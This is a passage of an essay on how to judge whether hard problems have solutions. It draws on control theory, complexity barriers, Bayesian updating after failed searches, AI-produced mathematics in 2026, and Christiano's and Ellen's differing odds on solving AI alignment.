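Something similar happened to the Swedish Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed while landing in February 1989. Stein attributes the crash to oscillations that began when the controller commanded faster movements than the control surfaces could make. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but the aircraft had a second accident with similar causes in August 1993, and it took another redesign to fix the problem.

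A controller can also fail because the model's numbers are slightly off. By the 1970s many theorists favoured linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer sets penalties for deviations from the target and for control effort, describes the random noise, and calculates the controller with the lowest average penalty. This controller combines a filter that estimates the state from noisy measurements with a rule that acts on the estimate. If the controller could measure the whole state, the optimal rule would guarantee a phase margin of 60°. Theorists wanted to know what margin was still guaranteed once the filter was added. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin.

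He proved it with a counterexample, the noisy system x₁′ = x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₂ + u, in which the controller can measure only x₁. The optimal controller depends on two numbers, f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where q is the weight on deviations relative to control effort and σ is the strength of the noise acting on the system. If the input acts m times as strongly as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)df is positive.

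With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10, so the loop becomes unstable once the input is more than 1% stronger than expected. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of about 0.01% is enough. Raising q and σ makes the margin smaller in this example, although designers often raised them because they thought it made a controller less sensitive.

Doyle's counterexample refuted a guarantee, but the control problem has good solutions. If noise is ignored, the rule u = −6(x₁ + x₁′) keeps the same system stable for any input strength above a third of the expected value. The weakness was in the method, which optimised average performance assuming the model was exactly right, so a designer who wanted a margin had to make it an explicit requirement.

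*Robust control* makes this request part of the problem. Doyle and Stein helped develop it in work on feedback design for uncertain systems with several inputs and outputs. The designer describes a set of systems, such as all those whose response at each frequency ω differs from the model's by at most a fraction w(ω), and looks for one controller that stabilises them all. For systems with one input and one output, the controller has to stabilise the model and keep |T(jω)| below 1/w(ω) at every frequency, where T = 1 − S. If the model could be wrong by 200% at some frequency, |T| must stay below one half there.

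This formulation also provides a test of solvability. To stabilise a system with an unstable pole p, a controller must make T equal to 1 at s = p. Suppose the possible error grows in proportion to frequency and reaches 100% at Ω rad/s. Then w|T| must reach at least p/Ω at some frequency, by a standard theorem of complex analysis, so no controller can stabilise the whole set if p is Ω or more. For the X-29, p is 6 and Ω is 40, so the ratio is only 0.15, which is consistent with an aircraft that could fly safely but could not meet every requirement at once. Theorists later found general methods for linear models that compute whether any controller meets such a bound and construct one if it exists.

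### Problems with no general test

Small changes to a control problem can make such a test impractical. In 1978 the Russian theorist Vladimir Kharitonov studied polynomials whose coefficients can each take any value in a given interval. He proved that every polynomial in such a family is stable if four particular ones are, so an engineer can check infinitely many systems with four calculations.

Many people tried to extend this result, for example to matrices whose entries lie in intervals. A 5-by-5 matrix with 25 uncertain entries has about 34 million extreme cases, and even if all of them are stable, a matrix in between may not be. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report that deciding whether all the matrices in such a family are stable is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard even if only some entries in a single row and column can vary.

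Realistic limits on the controller have the same effect. Kalman's test does not account for the size of the number 12,000 in the rule above. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997) proved in *NP-Hardness of Some Linear Control Design Problems* that if the engineer sets a maximum for each such number, deciding whether any controller within the limits stabilises the system becomes NP-hard. Finding one controller for several different systems is also NP-hard when it can use only their measured outputs. The difficulty also arises in robust control. Fu, in *Two Challenging Problems in Control Theory*, reviews complexity results for the structured singular value, which measures how much error of a specified form a control loop can tolerate.

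Some control problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. One example involves a machine with two modes, each of which multiplies the machine's state by a fixed matrix. A controller chooses a mode at every step, and the engineer wants a sequence of choices that, repeated over and over, brings the machine to rest from any starting state. If the sequence can have at most 50 steps, a computer could in principle try all 2 quadrillion or so possibilities. Without a limit on length, the question of whether such a sequence exists is undecidable in Turing's sense.

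An engineer may still be able to determine whether some sequence of modes brings a particular machine to rest. If one mode does so by itself, the answer is yes, and the engineer can quickly check any sequence that works. But a computer that tries longer and longer sequences without success can never conclude from the search alone that none works, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop looking.

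NP-hardness is a weaker obstacle. Blondel and Tsitsiklis warn against abandoning research on a problem because of it, since people routinely solve NP-hard problems in practice. An NP-hardness result concerns exact answers on the hardest inputs, and an engineer may not need exact answers or face those inputs. For the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit, a polynomial-time method can come within 1% of the best value.

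### What alignment lacks

A field can have tests like Kalman's only after its researchers agree on a model of the system that can also express the requirement, and on what counts as a solution. Kalman's model was the equation x′ = Ax + Bu, his requirement was that the system could reach any state x, and a solution was any input u. Wantzel used algebra as his model, and the Greek rules defined what counted as a solution.

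Alignment has no agreed mathematical model. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a neural network performs, but nobody has equations that predict which network a training method will produce or how that network will act in situations unlike its training. Nobody can write "does not deceive people" as a condition on the numbers inside a network either, the way a control engineer can write "x goes to zero". A builder in the ELK game, for example, has no single set of equations to test a proposal against.

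The class of solutions is only partly defined. Christiano narrowed it to competitive training algorithms, but these include algorithms nobody has thought of and have no common mathematical form. Other researchers would also accept ways of confining an AI system or limiting what it can do, and a proof that no training algorithm works would not rule those out.

Researchers can still get an exact answer about a small version of the problem by choosing a model and a class of solutions for it. Whether that answer carries over to real AI systems depends on how well the model fits them. The X-29's designers had well-tested equations and an exact theorem, but they could still have badly misjudged the aircraft if they had assumed its available bandwidth was 20 rad/s when it was 40.

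## Estimating the chance that a solution exists

Researchers who have no calculation like Kalman's can still estimate the probability that a solution exists and revise it when a search fails. The estimate will be rough, but anyone who starts a project or refuses to fund one is already acting on some estimate, and a numerical one is easier to check for consistency.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

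Even if a solution exists, a researcher needs some idea of how much effort finding it will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well.

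In the model, a problem has a difficulty D, and researchers solve it at the moment their total effort reaches D units. A unit could be a dollar or a year of one person's work. The researchers don't know D, so they choose a range from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could be necessary. Cotton-Barratt assumes that D is *log-uniform* over this range, which means that each doubling is equally likely to contain it. For example, D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 units as between 1 and 2. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

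ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If x is 1 and y is 1,000,000, going from 1 unit to 2 succeeds with probability ln 2 / ln 1,000,000 = 0.69/13.8, or about 5%. The range contains just under 20 doublings, and before work starts each has the same 5% chance of being the one that succeeds.

This assumes that the problem has a solution. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that it has none should halve the figures, so going from 1 unit to 2 succeeds only 2.5% of the time. The odds then change as the work continues without success:

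| Units spent without success | Chance that a solution exists | Chance that doubling the total effort finds it | Chance that one more unit finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 1 in 40 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 3.3% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 4.3% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 500,000 | 5% | 4.8% | 1 in 7 million |

The longer the work fails, the less likely it is that a solution exists. But the next doubling of effort becomes slightly more likely to succeed, because fewer doublings remain. A team may therefore be right to feel that its chances in the next doubling are as good as ever. However, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so the chance of success per unit of effort falls steeply.

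The numbers depend heavily on y, which is usually a guess. If y were a trillion instead of a million, 1,000 units of failure would lower the chance that a solution exists from 50% to 43%, not to 33%.

Cotton-Barratt also describes cases that the log-uniform range fits badly. Somebody who knows a slow but certain method, such as trying every encryption key, knows that D cannot exceed the resources that method requires, and may think it quite likely that nothing faster exists. A project that includes 1,000 units of routine work cannot succeed before that work is complete. People can also sometimes see that they are far from the goal. For example, nobody believes that spending another $100 on fusion will produce a reactor.

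An alternative is the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After z units without success, the chance that one more unit succeeds is α/z, where α is a constant that describes how tractable such problems are. The next doubling then has the same chance of success however long the search has gone on. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of problems that people have solved, but he thinks most people would find it easier to judge the limits x and y. An estimate based on solved problems would also be too optimistic for a problem that may have no solution, so the researcher would still have to assign some probability to there being none.

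### Updating after a failed search

The effect of a failed search on the odds does not depend on the log-uniform model. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a solution exists, and let s be the chance that the search would have found a solution if one existed.

Imagine 1,000 problems with p = 0.5 and s = 0.3. Of these, 500 have solutions, and the search finds 150 of them. It fails on the other 350 and on all 500 problems that have no solution. So 350 of the 850 failures concern solvable problems, and the chance that a solution exists has dropped from 0.5 to 350/850, or 0.41. In general, the new probability is

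p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

With s = 0.9, the search would have missed only 50 of the 500 solvable problems. It would have failed 550 times in all, and p′ is 50/550, or 0.09.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, because a failed search multiplies the odds that a solution exists by 1 − s. If two independent searches with s = 0.3 both fail, even odds fall to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is a probability of 0.33. If the second team only repeats what the first did, its s is close to zero, because s for the second search is the chance of finding a solution that the first team missed.

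The difficult part is estimating s. One way is to run the same kind of search on problems known to have solutions. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had kept private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, reported five successes. This suggests an s of about 0.5 for that model on problems of that kind, so its failure on a similar problem would lower p from 0.5 to 0.33. With only ten problems, however, s could easily be 0.2 or 0.8, which would put p′ anywhere from 0.44 to 0.17. For a problem that no human has solved, s is probably lower, because the First Proof problems were already known to be within human ability.

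The formula also has to change if the search could have found a refutation. Let r be the chance that it would have refuted the problem if no solution exists. When the search finds neither a solution nor a refutation,

p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a solution exists, and a search has a 0.9 chance of finding it if it does and a 0.9 chance of finding a refutation if it doesn't. If the search finds neither, the chance that a solution exists stays at 0.5. The failure is strong evidence that the question is hard but no evidence about the answer. If the search had only a 0.5 chance of finding a refutation, the same failure lowers the chance that a solution exists to 0.17, because the search was better at finding solutions than refutations. So when a powerful system fails to prove a conjecture, how much that counts against the conjecture depends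 partly on how well the system could have disproved it.

### When a stronger search is more informative

Better AI systems raise s, so their failures can be stronger evidence that no solution exists than earlier failures by people or weaker systems. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum complexity theory, had an open problem about two players who share entangled particles but cannot communicate. They play many copies at once of a game they cannot be sure of winning. In 2016, Yuen proved that their chance of winning every copy shrinks at least as fast as some inverse power of the number of copies, and he wanted to know whether it shrinks exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls giving the problem to GPT 5.5, which made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof from a stronger model, which started from Yuen's own paper and added techniques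 from operator theory. GPT 5.5's failure had been weak evidence against the theorem because its s was low. A failure by the stronger model would have been more informative, unless that model was just as good at finding refutations.

A strong model may also search only briefly. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained most of its October 2026 results by giving one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release included a proof of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function related to the spacing of primes. OpenAI did not obtain that proof by its standard procedure, so a failure of the standard procedure would have been weak evidence that no proof existed.

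A thousand runs of the same model are not a thousand independent searches. If every run tries the same few ideas, most of the increase in s comes from the first runs, and none of them will find a solution that needs a different idea. Varying the models, the prompts or the mathematical starting points would raise s more than repeating the same run.

Finally, a search can only find a solution that somebody would recognise. A correct proof is easy to recognise if a computer can check it. A training method that makes an AI honest is much harder to recognise, because people cannot check some of the AI's answers. An AI could propose thousands of methods, including one that works, and the search would still fail if nobody could tell which one it was.

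### Base rates from the mathematics of 2026

People often choose the initial value of p by looking at how often similar problems turned out to have solutions. Mathematics provided an unusually large sample in 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given its model, a rate of 9.3%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of errors, but three are too few to change the rate much.

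Not all of these results settle the original question. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions to special cases. So the model settled about 234 problems, or roughly 6% of those it tried.

The 94% of problems without a complete result are not evidence that most open problems have no solution. Suppose that half of the 4,000 had solutions of the kind requested, and that all 234 complete results were such solutions. Then s would be 234/2,000, or about 0.12, and failure on a problem would lower the chance that it has a solution only from 0.50 to 0.47. Some of the 234 were refutations, so s was lower and a failure would reduce the chance even less.

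A better guide to p would be the share of problems that turned out to have the hoped-for answer. Leech and colleagues come closest with a count of 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the 372. The true number of refutations is higher, because they count all general proofs separately, including proofs that something is impossible. For example, one of the October papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a refutation for anyone looking for such an algorithm, but it doesn't involve a counterexample.

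Several of the year's most famous results were refutations too. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than n. Points on a suitably scaled square grid come close to that limit, and for eighty years most experts thought that no arrangement did much better. In May an OpenAI model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Nine mathematicians checked the argument (Tran, *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture*). The Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, also turned out to be false, as did the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the expectation that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. Valiant's conjecture and Yuen's, however, turned out to be true.

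About half of the conjectures on this list turned out to be false, but the share among all famous conjectures may be different, because the list contains only questions that somebody settled, and mostly those that made news. Refuting a conjecture that experts believed is more surprising than proving it, so people hear about refutations more. The model may also be better at proofs than at refutations, or the reverse. Suppose 80% of 4,000 conjectures are true, and a search proves 5% of the true ones and refutes 15% of the false ones. It produces 160 proofs and 120 refutations, so 43% of the settled conjectures are false, although only 20% of all of them are. Nobody knows which kind of result this bias favors. A computer can often check a proposed counterexample quickly, which should help a search for refutations, but Tran thinks disproofs in Erdős's field are harder than proofs because somebody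 has to build an object.

The 78 counterexamples show only that at least 2% of the 4,000 problems had a negative answer. The true share could be above 90%, because the unsettled problems may also have negative answers. Still, the results are useful evidence against relying on expert confidence, since many specialists had treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Erdős's conjecture as almost certainly true. A researcher who bases an estimate of p mainly on such a consensus should therefore keep it further from 0 or 1 than the specialists do.

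The choice of problems affects the success rate as much as the reporting does. The October results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in a ranking made by AI systems, or 18%, twice the overall rate. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten successes, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many problems the model had failed to solve. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) later passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500, which would make the rate 2%. These rates reflect differences in the models, the problems and the effort spent, and none of them is an estimate of how many problems have solutions.

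Publishing a list of problems before anyone searches for solutions avoids part of this difficulty, because outsiders can see the failures. *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems that the research group Epoch AI built to track AI's mathematical ability. Mathematicians judge how significant each problem is. But the benchmark includes only problems that mathematicians thought worth posing, so its results may not apply to problems from another field.

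### Christiano's odds for alignment

The choice of comparison matters even more for alignment. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of meeting his worst-case standard, and put the chance that some strategy could meet it at about 50%. Taken literally, these figures imply that if such a strategy exists, all the work he expected people to do would have a 50–100% chance of finding it (an s between 0.5 and 1). That is high for a problem with no agreed mathematical statement.

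He based the 50% on what he called a soup of optimistic intuitions, and wrote that it would be crazy to be confident because of them. One came from his own progress: the project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he had since gone from feeling fairly hopeless to seeing plausible ways around the main obstacles, though he thought this was partly rediscovery of what others knew. Another was that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scale, so a good alignment method might be simple too.

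His most general argument was that theoretical problems usually get either a solution or a clear explanation of why there isn't one, and that worst-case alignment was more like a theoretical problem than a messy practical one. If alignment were impossible, somebody could probably say why, and he had not yet seen a good reason. The update formula supports this reasoning. If there was a 30% chance that a reason would have emerged by then if alignment is impossible, its absence raises p from 0.50 to 0.59. The failure to find a solution lowers p again, and if s was also 0.3, p returns to 0.50.

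The same holds for the later work. By Christiano's argument, a serious effort should have produced either a method or an explanation, and the ELK contest produced neither. If a method and an explanation were about equally likely, the lack of both is not evidence either way about whether worst-case alignment is possible. It is some evidence that this is not the kind of theoretical problem that usually gets settled, but not much, because only a few people worked on it for a few years. By comparison, researchers had worked on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for about 25 years before AI systems refuted it.

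The results of 2026 partly support Christiano's claim about theory. Questions that had been open for decades got definite answers, some positive and some negative, and many of the answers were short enough for a model to find in a few hours. But the search produced neither a solution nor an explanation for more than 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems. Christiano also said that he could not define the class of problems he meant, and that alignment is stated imprecisely, which was a big reason to be more sceptical about it than about other theory problems. He hoped that there was a precise problem underneath, but if there isn't, the record of mathematics is a poor guide to whether alignment can be solved.

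### Ellen's argument from priors

Remmelt Ellen, of AI Safety Camp, is much more pessimistic. He describes an engineering problem as a combination of requirements and argues that most possible combinations are impossible to satisfy. He says engineers don't notice this because they mainly hear about problems that people have solved or are still trying to solve. He adds that long-term safety for artificial general intelligence is among the most complex problems anyone has posed, so it would be odd to assume that it is solvable.

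His historical examples are people who were confident that a solution existed. Engineers wanted a data store spread over several computers that would always give every user the latest data and keep answering requests even when the network between the computers broke. Theorists proved that no system can do all of this. In 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert declared "we must know, we will know" the day after Gödel announced a theorem that ruled out Hilbert's programme for securing the foundations of mathematics.

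People can greatly overestimate the chance that a problem has a solution because they remember solvable problems more often than unsolvable ones. Suppose engineers try 1,000 problems, of which 300 have solutions. If people remember 90% of the solvable problems and 10% of the others, they remember 270 solvable and 70 unsolvable ones. They will think 79% of problems have solutions, when the true figure is 30%. Correcting this estimate requires knowing how often people remember each kind of problem, and nobody has those figures for engineering as a whole. Some failures, such as the search for a perpetual motion machine, are also remembered because they were impossible.

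His claim about most combinations of requirements depends on how one counts them. In the 3-SAT problem, for example, we can think of each variable as a design choice and each clause as a requirement. Nearly all random formulas with many variables have a solution when there are fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and nearly none do when there are more. So most problems are unsolvable only if they are heavily constrained. Engineers also usually start from something that works and ask for a little more, rather than choosing requirements at random, so the problems they pose are more likely to have solutions than problems drawn from all possible ones.

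Alignment has features of both kinds. A developer who wants next year's model to deceive people less often than this year's is seeking a modest change to an existing system. Ellen's problem is far more demanding. It requires machines that keep learning, modify their own code and hardware, act throughout the world, and remain safe for everyone forever. Nobody has built anything similar, and each extra requirement can only lower the chance that some design meets them all. Ellen's low estimate for that problem is compatible with Christiano's 50% for a competitive training algorithm, and with an even higher estimate for the developer's goal.

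Ellen also asks how researchers' beliefs would change if they studied the question carefully, given that most of them now assume that safety is possible. He implies that they would become more pessimistic. That may be a fair prediction about people who have never considered the question, but it doesn't give someone who has considered it a reason to lower their estimate further. Anyone who expects further study to make them more pessimistic should already be more pessimistic now.

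Neither comparison gives a number a funder could rely on. Treating worst-case alignment as a typical theory problem might justify a p of 0.5, while treating it as a heavily constrained engineering problem might justify 0.1. After a failed search with s = 0.3, and no realistic chance of a refutation, the two estimates become 0.41 and 0.07, so the choice of comparison still accounts for most of the difference. With s = 0.9 they become 0.09 and 0.01, and people starting from either estimate would agree that a solution probably doesn't exist. A search that strong would need a problem statement precise enough for the searchers to recognise success.

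## Reading the signs that a solution is out of reach

Most problems never get a search that strong, so researchers look for other signs that a solution is out of reach, such as a proof that a favourite method cannot work, or progress that has nearly stopped. Some of these signs count against every method, including those nobody has invented, while others count against only one, so a different method may still succeed.

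### Three barriers to P versus NP

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on their complexity theory blog, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) call P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. One of their examples of an NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Three barriers explain much of the failure to prove that no fast method exists.

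The first concerns *diagonalization*, the technique Turing used for the halting problem. The prover lists every program that might solve a problem and arranges for each to give a wrong answer somewhere. The prover only has to run the programs, not understand how they work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. An argument that relies only on running programs *relativizes*, meaning that it stays valid when all the programs can consult the same oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't. A relativizing argument would have to reach the same conclusion with both, so it can prove neither P = NP nor P ≠ NP.

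Their first oracle solves any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. A computer can try every candidate solution to an NP problem while reusing the same memory, so P equals NP with this oracle.

The second oracle holds a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and the problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. Someone given such a string can confirm that it is on the list with one question, so the problem is in NP. But a program that runs for n² steps can ask about at most 10,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100. Baker, Gill and Solovay answered "no" to all the program's questions and looked at its output. If the output was that the list had no string of that length, they added one the program had not asked about. Otherwise they left the list empty at that length. They repeated this for each polynomial-time program,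 using a new and sufficiently large length each time.

This result encouraged complexity theorists to study *circuits*, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates whose inner workings they can analyse. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so showing that some NP problem needs larger ones would prove P ≠ NP. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved such a bound for finding large groups of mutual friends, but only for circuits without NOT gates. Progress on unrestricted circuits was very slow, and by 2022 the best lower bound for an explicitly described problem with n inputs was about 3.1n gates.

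In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why. Each known proof used a property that no function with small circuits has. Anyone with a function's full table of values could test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table, and a random function had a reasonable chance of having it. They called such proofs *natural*.

Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute *pseudorandom functions*, which nobody without the secret key can feasibly distinguish from random ones. Suppose a natural proof used a property that half of all functions have. A random function would have the property half the time, but a pseudorandom function would never have it, because it has small circuits, so checking for the property would distinguish the two. Therefore, if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem needs circuits of more than polynomial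 size. A prover can avoid this barrier by using a property that very few functions have. Geometric Complexity Theory, for instance, looked for symmetries specific to particular functions.

By then, other theorists had found a way around relativization. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, writing "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x, and then evaluated the polynomials at numbers other than 0 and 1. They used this technique, called *arithmetization*, to prove several theorems that are false with some oracles. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetization cannot settle P versus NP either, even together with diagonalization. They let programs query both the oracle and a polynomial that agrees with it on strings of 0s and 1s. The known arithmetization proofs still work when one of the two classes being compared gets the polynomial and the other gets only the oracle.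 Theorists say such proofs *algebrize*.

P equals NP with some of these stronger oracles but not with others. To show that the two can differ, Aaronson and Wigderson needed an oracle where a program could not find a hidden string by evaluating the polynomial at well-chosen points. They proved that for any set of fewer than 2ⁿ points, some polynomial of degree at most two in each variable is zero at all of them but equals 1 at exactly one string of 0s and 1s. A program that has evaluated the polynomial only at those points therefore cannot determine whether the hidden string exists.

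Ryan Williams got past all three barriers in 2010, though for a much easier question. He designed an algorithm that analyses a certain weak type of circuit slightly faster than exhaustive search. He used it in a diagonalization argument to prove that such circuits cannot solve some problems much harder than those in NP. Researchers then looked for similar algorithms for stronger circuits.

Fortnow and Gasarch say in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that barrier results are meant to show that people need to look for new techniques. The three barriers do this well. Relativization and algebrization block proofs of either answer.

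### Lower bounds in late 2026

The proofs of Valiant's conjecture in November 2026 are the closest anyone has come to proving P ≠ NP. The conjecture compares two functions of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a matrix with n rows, each function is a sum of n! products, and the two differ only in the minus signs. Fortnow and Gasarch explain in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the signs make a big difference, because a computer can calculate the determinant in polynomial time by simplifying the matrix row by row. Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

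Anthropic proved that such a circuit needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, this equals n^((log n)^(1/3)), which is n³ for n = 2²⁷ (about 134 million) and n¹⁰ for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The exponent grows with n, so no polynomial number of gates is enough, but the bound is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ gates of the best known circuit. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3 on log n.

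Aaronson thinks both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier because they end with diagonalization. He expects there is also an explanation of how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization, but he doesn't know it yet. Baker, Gill and Solovay had shown that diagonalization alone could not settle P versus NP, but their theorem did not rule out combining it with a step that examines the circuit. Both companies' proofs take such a step when they compress the circuit before diagonalizing.

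Lower bounds had been advancing much more slowly. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was most excited, among ten results that OpenAI announced in August, by an arithmetic-circuit lower bound of order n² log log n. The factor log log n, with logarithms to base 2, stays below six for every n up to 10¹⁸.

Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt "in my bones" that one was not far off. Eight days later Fortnow and Gasarch advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist he considers the VP ≠ VNP result far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford told the magazine he thinks P versus NP will still need new ones.

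Their disagreement is about when somebody will prove that P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence that it is true hardly changed. He lowered it from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture.

### How the matrix multiplication exponent fell

Research on the exponent of matrix multiplication began in the late 1960s, when Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices needs eight multiplications, as in the schoolbook method. He found that seven are enough. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h. This also takes two multiplications, but both products can be reused in other entries. Computational Complexity's *Matrix Mult (you heard it here...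 third?)* (2011) calls his result a cautionary tale.

A way to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications also speeds up large ones, as Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). The method divides each large matrix into four blocks, multiplies the blocks using seven smaller matrix multiplications, and repeats the process for each of those. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds of division lead to 7¹⁰ multiplications (about 282 million), compared with 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) for the schoolbook method. The number of multiplications for n × n matrices therefore grows as n raised to the power log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807, rather than log₂ 8 = 3.

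Progress after that was fast until about 1990 and then extremely slow:

| Year | Found by | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.37287 |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.37286 |
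| 2024 | Alman, Duan and colleagues | 2.37134 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind | 2.37118 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

All the records from 1990 to August 2026 used the *laser method*, which Strassen introduced in 1986. It starts from a calculation known to need few operations, combines many copies of it, and deletes parts until only separate matrix multiplications remain. The number of operations in the original calculation then sets an upper limit on the number needed to multiply matrices. Coppersmith and Winograd found an especially good starting calculation, and later researchers analysed larger and larger combinations of it.

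In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that this analysis could never bring the exponent below 2.3725, and that a broad class of variants could not go below 2.3078. Since 2022, researchers have set records below 2.3725 by changing the analysis. A later paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, discussed in *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018), proved that no method in an even broader family can reach 2 from starting calculations like Coppersmith and Winograd's. In 2021, Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* described the latest record as the end of the line for the method.

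Many researchers still expected the true exponent to be 2. Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine that he wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and admitted that it was hard to separate scientific from wishful thinking.

### How an AI system reached 9/4

OpenAI's October method starts from the multiplication of polynomials. Two polynomials with a coefficients each can be multiplied using 2a − 1 multiplications, rather than the a² needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. One evaluates both polynomials at 2a − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point, and reconstructs the product from the results. Since polynomial multiplication needs so few multiplications, it is useful to know how much matrix multiplication one can extract from it.

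Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simplified proof. In essence, they define a number P(a, b) that measures how much matrix multiplication one can get from multiplying polynomials with a and b coefficients. It has these properties:

- P(a, b) = P(b, a), and P(1, b) = b.
- With a fixed, each extra coefficient in the second polynomial adds no more to P than the one before.
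- P(a, 4a − 1) is at least 3P(a, a), because one long multiplication contains three shorter ones.

Lengthening the second polynomial from a to 4a − 1 coefficients therefore adds at least 2P(a, a) in about 3a steps. The first step adds at least the average, 2P(a, a)/(3a). Lengthening the first polynomial has the same effect, so making both 1% longer raises P(a, a) by at least about 4/3 of a percent. P(a, a) therefore grows at least as fast as a^(4/3). But 2a − 1 multiplications can produce only a limited amount of matrix multiplication, so P(a, a) cannot exceed (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

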